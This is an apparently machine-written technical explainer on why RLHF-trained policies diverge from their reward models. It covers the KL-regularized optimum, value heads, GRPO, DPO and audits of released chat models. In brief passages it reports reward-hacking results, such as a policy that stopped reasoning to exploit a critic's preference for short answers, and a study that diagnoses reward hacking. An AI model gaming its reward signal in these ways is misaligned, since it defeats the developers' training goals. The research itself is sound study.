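# Divergence between reward model rankings and the actions of policies trained on them

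## Scorers, policies and what counts as a disagreement between them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers use these numbers to train a second model, the policy, which writes the responses. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible response, and the user sees one response sampled from those probabilities. Reward models are one kind of *scorer*, a network whose numbers rank a policy's possible outputs. After training, the policy's own ranking often differs from the scorer's, and researchers have looked for such differences in chat models, game-playing programs and robot controllers.

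Suppose a user pastes in a household budget with an incorrect total and asks whether the total is right. Response A reads "No, the items add up to 1,140." Response B reads "Yes, that looks right." The reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. Before training, the policy wrote A 1% of the time and B 50% of the time. After training against this reward model, it writes A 6% of the time and B 41%. Training has moved the policy toward the higher-scoring response, but the user is still much more likely to get B than A. These numbers are invented, but a policy that met its training objective perfectly could produce them if the training penalized departures from the starting model heavily enough.

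### How the scores get into the policy

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between responses and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI made this recipe standard with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). According to Lambert, InstructGPT's training used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

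The raw material for a reward model is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person chose. Nobody writes down a score. The scores come out of a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, under which the chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

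With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the formula gives A a 73% chance. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 give the same result, since a constant added to both cancels out. To train the reward model, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs one number at the end of the text, and minimize −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the preference pairs. The loss is 0.31 for a pair the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair it ranks incorrectly by one point, so training mostly corrects mistakes. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare. A sensible test of disagreement therefore compares only responses to the same prompt.

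For the reinforcement learning step, RLHF has traditionally used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response and the reward model scores it. PPO then subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy gives the response more probability than the *reference model* does. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, and a coefficient, beta (β), sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting reward has to be compared with what the policy usually gets on that prompt. A reward of 1.0 is high if the policy usually gets 0.5, but low if it usually gets 2.0.

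The comparison comes from a *value head*, or critic, a network that takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts how much reward will follow. If it predicted 0.6 at some token (a word or piece of a word) and the response went on to receive 1.0, that token has an *advantage* of +0.4. PPO raises the probability of a token with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. It stops adjusting a token once its probability has moved by more than a set proportion, often 20%, since the last batch of responses. PPO therefore compares each response with a forecast of what the policy would have received anyway, and never needs to compare A with B. If the policy writes A once in a hundred tries, A's high score seldom enters the calculation.

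Reward models and value heads look alike, and Lambert notes that developers commonly initialize the value head from the reward model's weights. But a reward model scores a finished text, while a value head predicts the reward for an unfinished one, assuming the current policy writes the rest. When the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the ideal value head outputs the probability that the current policy will reach a correct answer from that point.

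The reward model and the value model normally play no part in answering the user. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Don't throw away your value model!* that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after PPO, and often never save or release the value head. When a chatbot writes response B, then, no reward model has scored B. The reward model influenced B only through training months earlier, when its scores for the policy's responses shaped the policy's weights. One exception is best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n responses and keeps the one that the scorer rates highest. Anthropic mentioned using a scoring model to pick among parallel attempts when it announced Claude 4, though Lambert found that as of 2026 the technique had not become common in openly documented recipes for reasoning models.

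Direct preference optimization (DPO) (Rafailov et al., 2023) trains the policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its scorer is an *implicit reward*, computed from how far the policy's probability for a response has moved from the reference model's.

### Three different measurements

"The policy disagrees with its scorer" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

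A **ranking reversal** occurs when, of two fixed responses, the policy gives the higher probability to the one with the lower score. In the budget example, the response that scores 2.0 has a probability of 6%, while the one that scores 1.0 has a probability of 41%. A reversal shows that the policy and the scorer order these two texts differently. It doesn't show that training failed, since the policy in the example had moved a long way towards A. It also doesn't mean that the policy will write either text, because real responses run to hundreds of tokens and the probability of any particular one is minute.

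Differences in length can also make a policy appear to disagree with a scorer. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every extra token shrinks it. Fifty tokens at 80% each come to about 1 in 70,000. A hundred tokens at 85% each come to about 1 in 11 million, even though the policy gives each of those tokens a higher probability. If the scorer rates the longer text higher, the pair counts as a reversal, possibly only because of the difference in length. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports results both with and without a correction for length. It also points out that the corrected figure has an awkward status, because nobody knows how to sample from length-corrected probabilities. The policy samples from the uncorrected ones.

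To measure a **sampling shortfall**, the researcher samples a response from the policy, scores it, and compares it with other responses the policy could have written, usually by drawing more of them. Suppose the policy writes A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, and their scores are 2, 1 and 0. The policy and the scorer rank the responses in the same order, so there is no reversal, yet 60% of single draws score below A. If the researcher draws four responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, it is A 87% of the time.

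A shortfall of this kind shows that the policy can already produce something its scorer rates higher, which is useful to know when considering best-of-n. But it is weak evidence of a conflict between policy and scorer, because any policy that spreads its probability over responses with different scores will have a shortfall, and the penalty in RLHF exists partly to keep that spread. It would be more informative to compare the shortfall with what the spread alone would produce, but a raw best-of-n gain isn't enough to make that comparison.

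Value heads allow a different test, which looks for disagreements over a single step. Suppose a game-playing agent can go left or right, and its policy gives left a probability of 70% and right 30%. A researcher tries both moves in a simulator and feeds the resulting positions to the value head, which returns 0.55 for left and 0.62 for right. The more likely move therefore leads to the position with the lower value. If the value head's forecasts are accurate and neither move gives an immediate reward, the agent would get more reward on average by going right this once and then following its policy as usual.

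Both conditions can fail. If going left earns an immediate reward of 0.10, its total is 0.65 and the disagreement disappears. Immediate rewards also matter for language models trained with PPO, because each token receives its share of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Liu and colleagues therefore added the reward at each step to the value of the state after it. The forecasts can also be wrong. The value head learns from the policy's own runs, so it has less data on what follows moves the policy rarely makes.

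Liu and colleagues report a similar real case. Their PPO-trained policy was meant to continue gloomy openings in a positive direction. For the opening "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", the policy's most likely next word was "bad", which leads to a gloomy ending. When they ran a search that evaluated continuations with the value head from the same training run, "person" ranked first, and the sentence ended positively. The search looked several tokens ahead, so it went beyond a one-step test, but it shows a policy and its own critic pointing to different words.

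How much a one-step disagreement reveals about the policy depends on how well the value head can tell one step from another, and value heads have done this poorly for language models that reason at length. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PPO critics on mathematical reasoning. It stopped responses at fixed points, had the policy finish many times from each point, and measured how often the policy succeeded. It then compared the change in success rate between two points with the change the critic predicted. The critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, which is no better than chance. In one response, the policy's measured chance of success fell by 0.99 after it wrote the false claim "The only solution is x=0", but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

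Such critics can still be useful. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well a critic could distinguish successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same problem. With 4,096 tokens of the reasoning to go on, their critic ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 84% of the time. With only the first few hundred tokens, it was near chance. A value head can thus rank whole attempts fairly well even if it is bad at ranking possible next steps, the ability that a one-step test relies on and that Wang and colleagues found missing. Their result concerns language models with a single reward at the end, and it doesn't carry over to critics in board games or robotics, which train under different conditions.

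### The policy's own scorer and human labels

Many of the best-known figures in this area come from comparing the policy with something other than its scorer. Chen and colleagues define *ranking accuracy* as the share of preference pairs in which the policy assigns at least as much probability to the response the dataset's labellers preferred as to the other one. This measure doesn't involve a reward model, and they explicitly distinguish it from the accuracy of a reward model, or of DPO's implicit reward, on the same pairs. They found that well-known chat models score below 60% on common datasets, which is easy to misread as evidence that policies disagree with their reward models.

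How often a policy and a reward model each match human labels doesn't determine how often they match each other. For example, the policy's order might match the human label on 55 of 100 preference pairs, and the reward model's order on 70. If the policy is right only where the reward model is also right, they agree on 85 pairs. If their errors overlap as little as possible, they agree on 25. Only a direct comparison of the policy with the reward model can show how often they agree.

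*It Takes Two* (2024) compared a reward model's scores with the choices of human annotators, who judged pairs of responses from two policies without knowing which policy had written which. The scores and the choices conflicted on about 40% of the pairs. A policy that followed the reward model's ranking exactly would therefore have disagreed with the annotators on those pairs, and a study using human labels would have attributed all of that disagreement to the policy rather than the reward model.

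Reward models track human choices better in some score ranges than in others. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that the gap between two responses' scores predicted fairly well how often people would choose the higher-scoring one, as long as the scores stayed in the range the researchers had checked. They found significant failures as reinforcement learning pushed towards much higher scores. Human labels are therefore a better stand-in for the policy's own scorer early in training, and a poor one late in training, when the policy has changed most.

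Researchers fall back on labels partly because companies that release a chat model's weights often don't release the reward model, while preference datasets are public. Comparing the policy with labels tests whether it orders responses as people do, which is worth knowing but is a different question from whether it orders them as the reward model does.

### Which scorers current models have

Many reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 had neither a reward model nor a value head, so the question of whether the policy disagrees with one doesn't apply to them.

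The value head was the first component that researchers dropped. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic's forecast with the average reward of a group of responses that the policy writes to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts this average from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. If one of four attempts at a problem is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so every token of the correct attempt gets about +1.73 and every token of the others about −0.58. A critic is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek used GRPO again for the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and according to *EVPO* (2026) it has since become the dominant approach.

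Much of this work has also dropped the learned reward model. For mathematics and code, a short program can check the answer, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a general shift from learned preference rewards to such checks. The shift is far from complete. In Lambert's summary of the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, the last stage mixes checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. A single released model may well have been trained with both kinds of reward.

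What anyone can test depends on which of these a model trained with:

| Training method | Learned scorers | Disagreements that a researcher can measure |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Reward model, value head | Ranking reversals, sampling shortfalls, one-step disagreements |
| PPO with an answer checker | Value head | One-step disagreements; the other two only against the checker |
| GRPO with a reward model | Reward model | Ranking reversals, sampling shortfalls |
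| GRPO with an answer checker | None | Ranking reversals and sampling shortfalls, only against the checker |
| DPO | Implicit reward | Ranking reversals, sampling shortfalls |

A checker ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, but it doesn't rank correct answers against each other or incorrect answers against each other. So if a policy favours a rambling correct proof over a clean correct one, that doesn't count as a disagreement with the checker.

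Critics may be coming back into use. Wang and colleagues rebuilt theirs to add up a contribution from each token, which raised its accuracy on the direction of change from 50.7% to 52.7%. That is barely above chance, but the policies they trained with it scored 7 to 8 points higher than standard PPO on mathematical reasoning benchmarks. Li and colleagues used a frozen critic as the reward itself. When they gave the policy the critic's raw score, the policy stopped reasoning, because the critic scored shorter answers higher among equally correct answers to a problem. This run failed because the policy followed its scorer closely. Training worked only after they corrected the score for length and reduced it to a yes or no.

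## What the training objective asks the policy to do with the scores

In the invented budget example, training raised the probability of response A from 1% to 6% and left B at 41%, although the reward model scored A one point higher. Those figures come from a formula that gives the best policy RLHF training could reach for a given reward model, reference model and value of β. That policy often gives more probability to the lower-scoring of two responses.

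### The policy that maximizes the objective

RLHF training aims for a high average score with little departure from the reference model. For a single prompt x, the quantity to maximize is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x,y) is the score of response y, and E averages over the responses that the policy π writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the same responses. It is zero if the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model rarely would.

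Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the maximum in a few lines. Both terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one:

J(π) = −β · E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β].

The last two terms in the bracket are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). These products don't add up to 1 over all responses, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a proper distribution:

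π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that DPO has the same optimum if its assumptions about human preferences hold.

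The optimal policy therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the scores as the evidence. A smaller β gives the scores more weight. As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model can produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes this limit.

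### When the optimum reverses the scorer's order

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms leaves a simple sum:

log [π*(a|x) / π*(b|x)] = log [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] + (r(x,a) − r(x,b)) / β.

The optimal log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the score gap divided by β. Suppose that a scores higher but the reference model gives b more probability. The optimal policy still gives b more probability whenever

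r(x,a) − r(x,b) < β · log [π_ref(b|x) / π_ref(a|x)].

Suppose the reference model produces b 20 times as often as a, and a scores one point higher. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the optimal policy produces a more often than b only when β is below about one third. The table shows how often the optimal policy would produce a, out of the times it produces either a or b.

| β | Factor by which the score gap multiplies a's odds | Optimal odds | Share of a |
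|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 to 1 for b | 12% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.7 to 1 for b | 27% |
| 0.33 | about 20 | about even | 50% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 7.4 to 1 for a | 88% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | about 1,100 to 1 for a | 99.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a one-point gap means that 73% of judges would choose a over b. At β = 0.5, the policy that maximizes the training objective still writes b 73% of the time.

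*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule in a small simulation with two good outputs. One had a reward of 0.75 and the other a reward of 1.0, but the reference model gave the higher-reward output only about a seventh as much probability. Under the rule, the policy should switch from favouring one output to favouring the other at β ≈ 0.132. Among policies trained at several settings, the one at β = 0.15 favoured the lower-reward output and the one at β = 0.10 favoured the higher-reward output.

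The optimal policy preserves the scorer's order in how much each response's probability changes relative to the reference policy. Rearranging the formula for π* gives β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β · log Z(x). The left side is DPO's implicit reward. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) note in their account of DPO that the last term is the same for every response to the prompt. So at the optimum, the implicit reward ranks all responses to a prompt exactly as the scorer does, though their probabilities may be ordered differently. In the budget example, A's probability grew sixfold and B's shrank by about a fifth. The ratio between those changes is about 7.3, which matches a one-point gap at β = 0.5, allowing for rounding.

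With responses of realistic length, the reference model's odds can be enormous. Suppose responses a and b are each 300 tokens long, and the reference model's probabilities for b's tokens are typically 10% higher than for a's. The odds in favor of b are then more than a trillion to one, or a log-odds of about 29. At β = 0.1, a would have to score 2.9 points higher than b to overtake it, a gap at which about 95% of judges would choose a. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, a gap of 0.03 would be enough. The number of reversals the objective requires thus depends heavily on β, which developers choose, and on the scale of the reward model's scores, since halving every score gap has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β.

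If two responses get the same score, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, whatever the value of β. An answer checker gives every correct answer the same reward, so if the reference model writes a clumsy correct proof 15 times as often as an elegant one, the optimal policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the rewards can prevent this. They give every response above a quality threshold a bonus that exactly offsets the reference model's preference, which makes all good responses equally probable at the optimum.

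### The same rule in terms of raters

Chen and colleagues restate the optimum for preference pairs, using the share of raters who prefer one response instead of a score. Call the preferred response w, the other one l, and the share of raters who chose w α. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap equals log [α / (1 − α)], so the rule becomes

π*(w|x) / π*(l|x) = [π_ref(w|x) / π_ref(l|x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β).

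"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" defines a dataset's *idealized ranking accuracy* as the share of its pairs for which the right-hand side exceeds 1. A policy would achieve this accuracy if it optimized the RLHF or DPO objective perfectly on true human preferences. For a pair where the reference model favours the wrong response 20 to 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 ranks the pair correctly only if more than 82% of raters agree on the better response. Agreement of 58% is enough at β = 0.1, and more than 95% is needed at β = 1.

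The formula requires the true proportion of raters who prefer w, but most preference datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's. If a single rater picks w, the estimated α is 1, which makes the optimal odds infinite, so the pair counts as correct however badly the reference model ranks it. Chen and colleagues warn against treating one person's choice as a unanimous preference, and they replace an α of 1 with a slightly smaller number when they compute the formula. Idealized accuracies from such data are probably too high, because pairs on which people disagree look unanimous.

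The formula also assumes a reward model that reproduces the raters' proportions exactly. A policy can therefore fall below the formula's idealized accuracy because its reward model is wrong, because its training stopped short, or both. Chen and colleagues found released chat models well below that level.

### Why training stops short of the optimum

The derivation compares all possible policies at once, whereas training starts at the reference model and moves in small steps, using only the responses that the policy writes. If the policy writes eight responses per prompt, a response that it produces once in a thousand tries appears in fewer than 1% of these groups of eight.

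Even when the gradient (the direction and size of the weight change) takes every response into account, rare responses gain ground slowly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for each outcome and trains on reward alone. They proved that the log-odds of outcome i over outcome j change at a rate of

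p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and A is its advantage over the policy's average reward. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability. In the 20-to-1 example, a's log-odds start to rise at a rate of 0.09, compared with 0.5 if the two responses had started out equally likely. At 1,000 to 1, the rate is 0.002. The penalty doesn't alter these starting rates, because it exerts no pull while the policy and the reference model are still identical.

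A language model doesn't store a separate number for each response, so training that makes similar answers more likely can also make a rare good answer more likely. But the probability factor may help explain an odd result from GX-Chen and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2 at random and gave both answers the same reward. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up writing only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio between them. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training must have widened it.

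Sinha and colleagues go further and call collapse onto one outcome unavoidable when training maximizes expected reward. That is true only when the objective has no penalty term. With β above zero, the optimum is still π*, which gives some probability to everything the reference model can write. The penalty counteracts the drift toward one outcome, though a weak penalty may do so too late to matter.

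Slow progress on rare responses is part of a more general problem. With only two possible responses, the starting rate is 2 · p_a · p_b times the score gap, and the variance of the scores is p_a · p_b times the gap squared. Both are small when the policy nearly always writes the same response or when the two responses score about the same. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for language models in general. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the scores raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the response and on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. If everything the policy is likely to write scores about the same, the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt, even if much better responses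 exist. The paper also shows that PPO has the same problem.

They also found a considerable number of such prompts in three of the seven datasets in GRUE, a benchmark for training language models with reinforcement learning. The scores for these prompts barely varied and were well below the best possible, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature didn't solve the problem. Training the model on example answers first helped most, since it gave the model some better responses to sample. On some datasets, training on examples for 1% of the prompts led to 96% of the reward reached with examples for every prompt.

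Two scorers with the same ranking can therefore produce different policies. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using a large reward model in place of human judgment. They made a copy that ranked every pair of responses identically but gave likely responses closer scores, which cut the variance of the scores from 0.256 to 0.111. They also trained five ordinary reward models. These ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but their score variances were higher, from 0.31 to 0.63. They then used each scorer to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model.

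Despite its perfect ranking, the copy improved the policy's true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. Across the scorers, variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated negatively with both. But there were few scorers, and one was built to be accurate and slow, so these negative correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off earlier under the imperfect scorers and sometimes fell. Developers commonly stop after a few passes through the data for this reason, so some of the policy's distance from the optimum is deliberate.

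Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, encountered the same obstacle in a current reasoning setup. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, drawing eight answers per problem, and compared two AI judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One judge's probabilities were about twice as close to the true rate of correct answers. It also ranked answers better. When only one of the eight answers was correct, it put that answer first 59% of the time, against 52% for the other judge. Yet the policies trained with the two judges scored 76.8% and 75.5% on 500 test problems, a difference within the noise.

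Their explanation is that in 57% of the groups, all eight answers were correct or all eight were wrong. Neither judge could rank a right answer above a wrong one in those groups, so better ranking could help only in the other 43%. This fits the mathematics, but a follow-up experiment suggests that it doesn't fully explain the result. On hard problems, they gave wrong answers partial credit according to how far the reasoning got before its first error, so that groups with no correct answer still produced a gradient. The policy scored 75.7%, against 75.3% for one trained on the answer key alone, and this difference was again within the noise. Each comparison used a single run per reward, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

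Even unlimited training might miss the optimum, because a network may be unable to represent it. The best available policy is then the one with the smallest divergence KL(π ‖ π*), and Dymetman shows that it can be quite unlike π*. In his toy example, three of five outputs are correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct output. With his numbers, the second policy scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.06, even though it is much further from the ideal distribution. He argues that lowering β in practice therefore tends to produce policies that repeat a few correct answers.

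### What the value head contributes

Nothing in PPO's loss makes the policy choose the token that leads to the highest rating from its value head, even though the two are trained together. The value head rates the text so far. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the prompt and the tokens written so far the *state*, and the next token the *action*. Finding the token with the highest value would require appending every token in the vocabulary in turn, about 32,000 for the early Llama models, and running the value head on each result. PPO evaluates only the token that the policy sampled.

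For that token, PPO subtracts the value head's forecast, which serves as a baseline, from the reward to get the advantage. Subtracting the same number from every response's reward doesn't change the average update, because the responses' probabilities always add up to 1 and can't all rise together. A good forecast makes the updates less noisy, while one that is too high by the same amount for every response to a prompt makes them noisier without changing their average direction, at least before PPO's limit on step size takes effect.

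Many implementations also estimate a token's advantage using the value head's predictions for later points in the response, so errors in those predictions can push the policy in the wrong direction. Even then, PPO never checks whether another token would have led to a higher value.

The optimum doesn't require the highest-valued token either. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty is spread over the tokens. The value V* of an unfinished text s under the optimal policy is therefore the expected final score minus the expected penalties still to come. The earlier derivation, applied to the next token t, gives

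π*(t|s) = π_ref(t|s) · exp((V*(s,t) − V*(s)) / β),

where V*(s,t) is the value after adding t. The reference model's preference can outweigh a difference in value just as it can outweigh a difference in score.

Suppose two possible next tokens lead to texts with values of 0.55 and 0.62, and β is 0.1. If the reference model gives the first token 82% and the second 18%, the optimal policy gives them 70% and 30%. The policy still favors the token with the lower value, so a researcher who compared only the values would record a disagreement. The penalty for departing from the reference model explains the difference. It adds 0.016 to the first token's value because the policy lowered that token's probability, and subtracts 0.054 from the second's because the policy raised it, which brings both to about 0.566. At the exact optimum, this total is the same for every possible next token. If a gap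 remains after including the penalty, either training hasn't reached the optimum or the value head's predictions are wrong.

### Telling required reversals from failed training

With the scorer, the reference model and β, a researcher can calculate the optimal log-odds for any pair of responses and compare them with the trained policy's. This comparison reveals faults that a count of reversals would miss or misjudge. In the 20-to-1 example at β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes b 73% of the time, so a policy that does the same has a reversal but no fault in its training. A policy that writes b 95% of the time has the same reversal, but its training has achieved nothing, since those are the reference model's odds. A policy that writes a 60% of the time matches the scorer's order but has moved further from the reference model than the objective justifies. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes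 a more often than b, so any reversal on this pair is a failure of training.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes a similar separation for a different measure, the chance that two samples from a model are identical. It divides the gap between a trained policy and a human target into a part caused by the objective and a part caused by limited data, limited network capacity and incomplete optimization. More data can shrink the second part under suitable conditions, but it can't remove the first. Likewise, only a change to β, the rewards or the reference model can remove the reversals that the objective requires.

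"Failure" here only means missing the optimum of the stated objective. If the reward model is wrong about a pair, a policy that missed the optimum may be the better one. The calculation's accuracy also depends on the β used, and some recent recipes for reasoning models have no penalty at all. Dymetman cites work arguing that the penalty unnecessarily restricts long chains of reasoning. Without a penalty, the objective never requires the policy to give a lower-scoring response more probability than the best one, so if the policy still does this, the cause lies in its training.

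## Audits of released chat models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues compared released chat models with the optimum of their training objective. They tested four preference-trained models: Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, Google's Gemma 7B IT, and two models trained with DPO, Tulu 2 DPO 7B and Zephyr 7B DPO. They also tested ten models without preference training, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to the pre-DPO versions of Tulu 2 and Zephyr.

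The test pairs came from six public datasets, with 1,000 random examples from each. The datasets define "preferred" differently. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between two chatbot replies. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) consists of Reddit comments, and a comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but got more upvotes. GPT-4 labeled the pairs in UltraFeedback. AlpacaFarm's validation set records four raters' separate votes on each pair, which are necessary to calculate idealized accuracy.

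For each pair, Chen and colleagues calculated the probability of each finished response given the prompt by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to the response's tokens. They did not have the models generate any text during the audit.

On the HH-RLHF test set, the four chat models ranked 46% to 47% of pairs correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. Correcting for length raised this to 51% to 53%. On UltraFeedback, a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, and no chat model beat the 4% expected from guessing. Scores were about 60% or lower on every dataset except a synthetic one, where three of the four models exceeded 94% with the length correction.

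On AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues could set the scores beside idealized accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy | Median idealized accuracy | Accuracy, length-corrected | Median idealized accuracy, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

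The gap between actual and idealized accuracy runs from 19 points, for Gemma with the length correction, to 59 points, for Llama without it.

Models without preference training scored about the same. Zephyr's uncorrected accuracy on AlpacaFarm rose from 41.5% before DPO to 42.1% after, a net gain of at most six pairs. Tulu 2 went from 41.9% to 42.1%. GPT-2 scored 40.2%, the same as Llama 2 Chat. Because the measure gives those two models the same score, it is little evidence of how well either one answers questions, and Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

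### How length affects the scores

Length probably explains much of why the uncorrected scores fall below 50%. A token with a probability of 37% has a log-probability of −1 nat (the unit used with natural logarithms). At an average of −1 nat per token, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −100 and a 150-token answer has −150. The longer answer is therefore about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable, even if it is the only correct one. To match the shorter answer, its tokens would need an average probability of 51%. An average of −1 nat per token is realistic, since the starting model's responses in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) averaged −1.5.

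Labellers tend to prefer longer answers. The results of *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) imply that picking the longer response matches their choice roughly 61% of the time on HH-RLHF and 67% on SHP. A policy that always assigned the shorter response a higher probability would then score about 39% on HH-RLHF and 33% on SHP. The chat models' uncorrected scores on SHP were close to that or lower, at 35% to 36% on the training pairs and 23% to 24% on the test pairs. The uncorrected audit on SHP may therefore have measured little more than which comment was shorter.

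The length correction replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean. Two answers that average one nat of negative log-probability per token then both score 37%, whatever their lengths. This makes the comparison fairer, but the score no longer describes how the policy samples. Suppose a 100-token answer averages 0.9 nats per token and a 150-token answer averages 0.8. The corrected ranking puts the longer answer first, but the totals are 90 and 120 nats, so the policy is about 10¹³ times as likely to write that particular short answer as the long one.

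The uncorrected ranking doesn't show whether the policy tends to write long or short answers either. There are vastly more possible texts of 150 tokens than of 100, so a policy could write long answers nine times out of ten even though each is far less probable than a typical short one.

Averaging also has its own bias towards predictable text. When the 2026 reward-hacking experiment added a bonus for a high average log-probability, the average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but the responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and became repetitive, and their quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. *SimPO* (2024), a variant of DPO, nonetheless uses the average log-probability as its implicit reward. It argues that DPO trains the policy on the change from the reference model, while generation depends on the policy's own probabilities. Using the sum instead would force the policy to inflate the probability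 of long responses whenever the preferred response was longer.

Length also casts doubt on the idealized accuracies in the table. Chen and colleagues didn't know which β many developers had used, so they calculated the idealized accuracy for five values between 0.01 and 10 and took the median. Raising β can only lower this accuracy, so the median is the figure for β = 1. At that setting, a three-to-one vote shifts the optimal log-odds by 1.1 nats, and a unanimous vote, which they treat as odds of 1,000 to 1, shifts them by 6.9. Neither shift is enough to rank the preferred answer first if it is 20 tokens longer and each extra token lowers its log-probability by one nat. Unless such pairs are very rare in AlpacaFarm, the uncorrected optimum's accuracy at β = 1 should be well below 99%.

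The length-corrected optimum has a different problem. The training objective applies the shift to the response as a whole, but this optimum applies the same 1.1 nats to the average per token, where it is a very large change.

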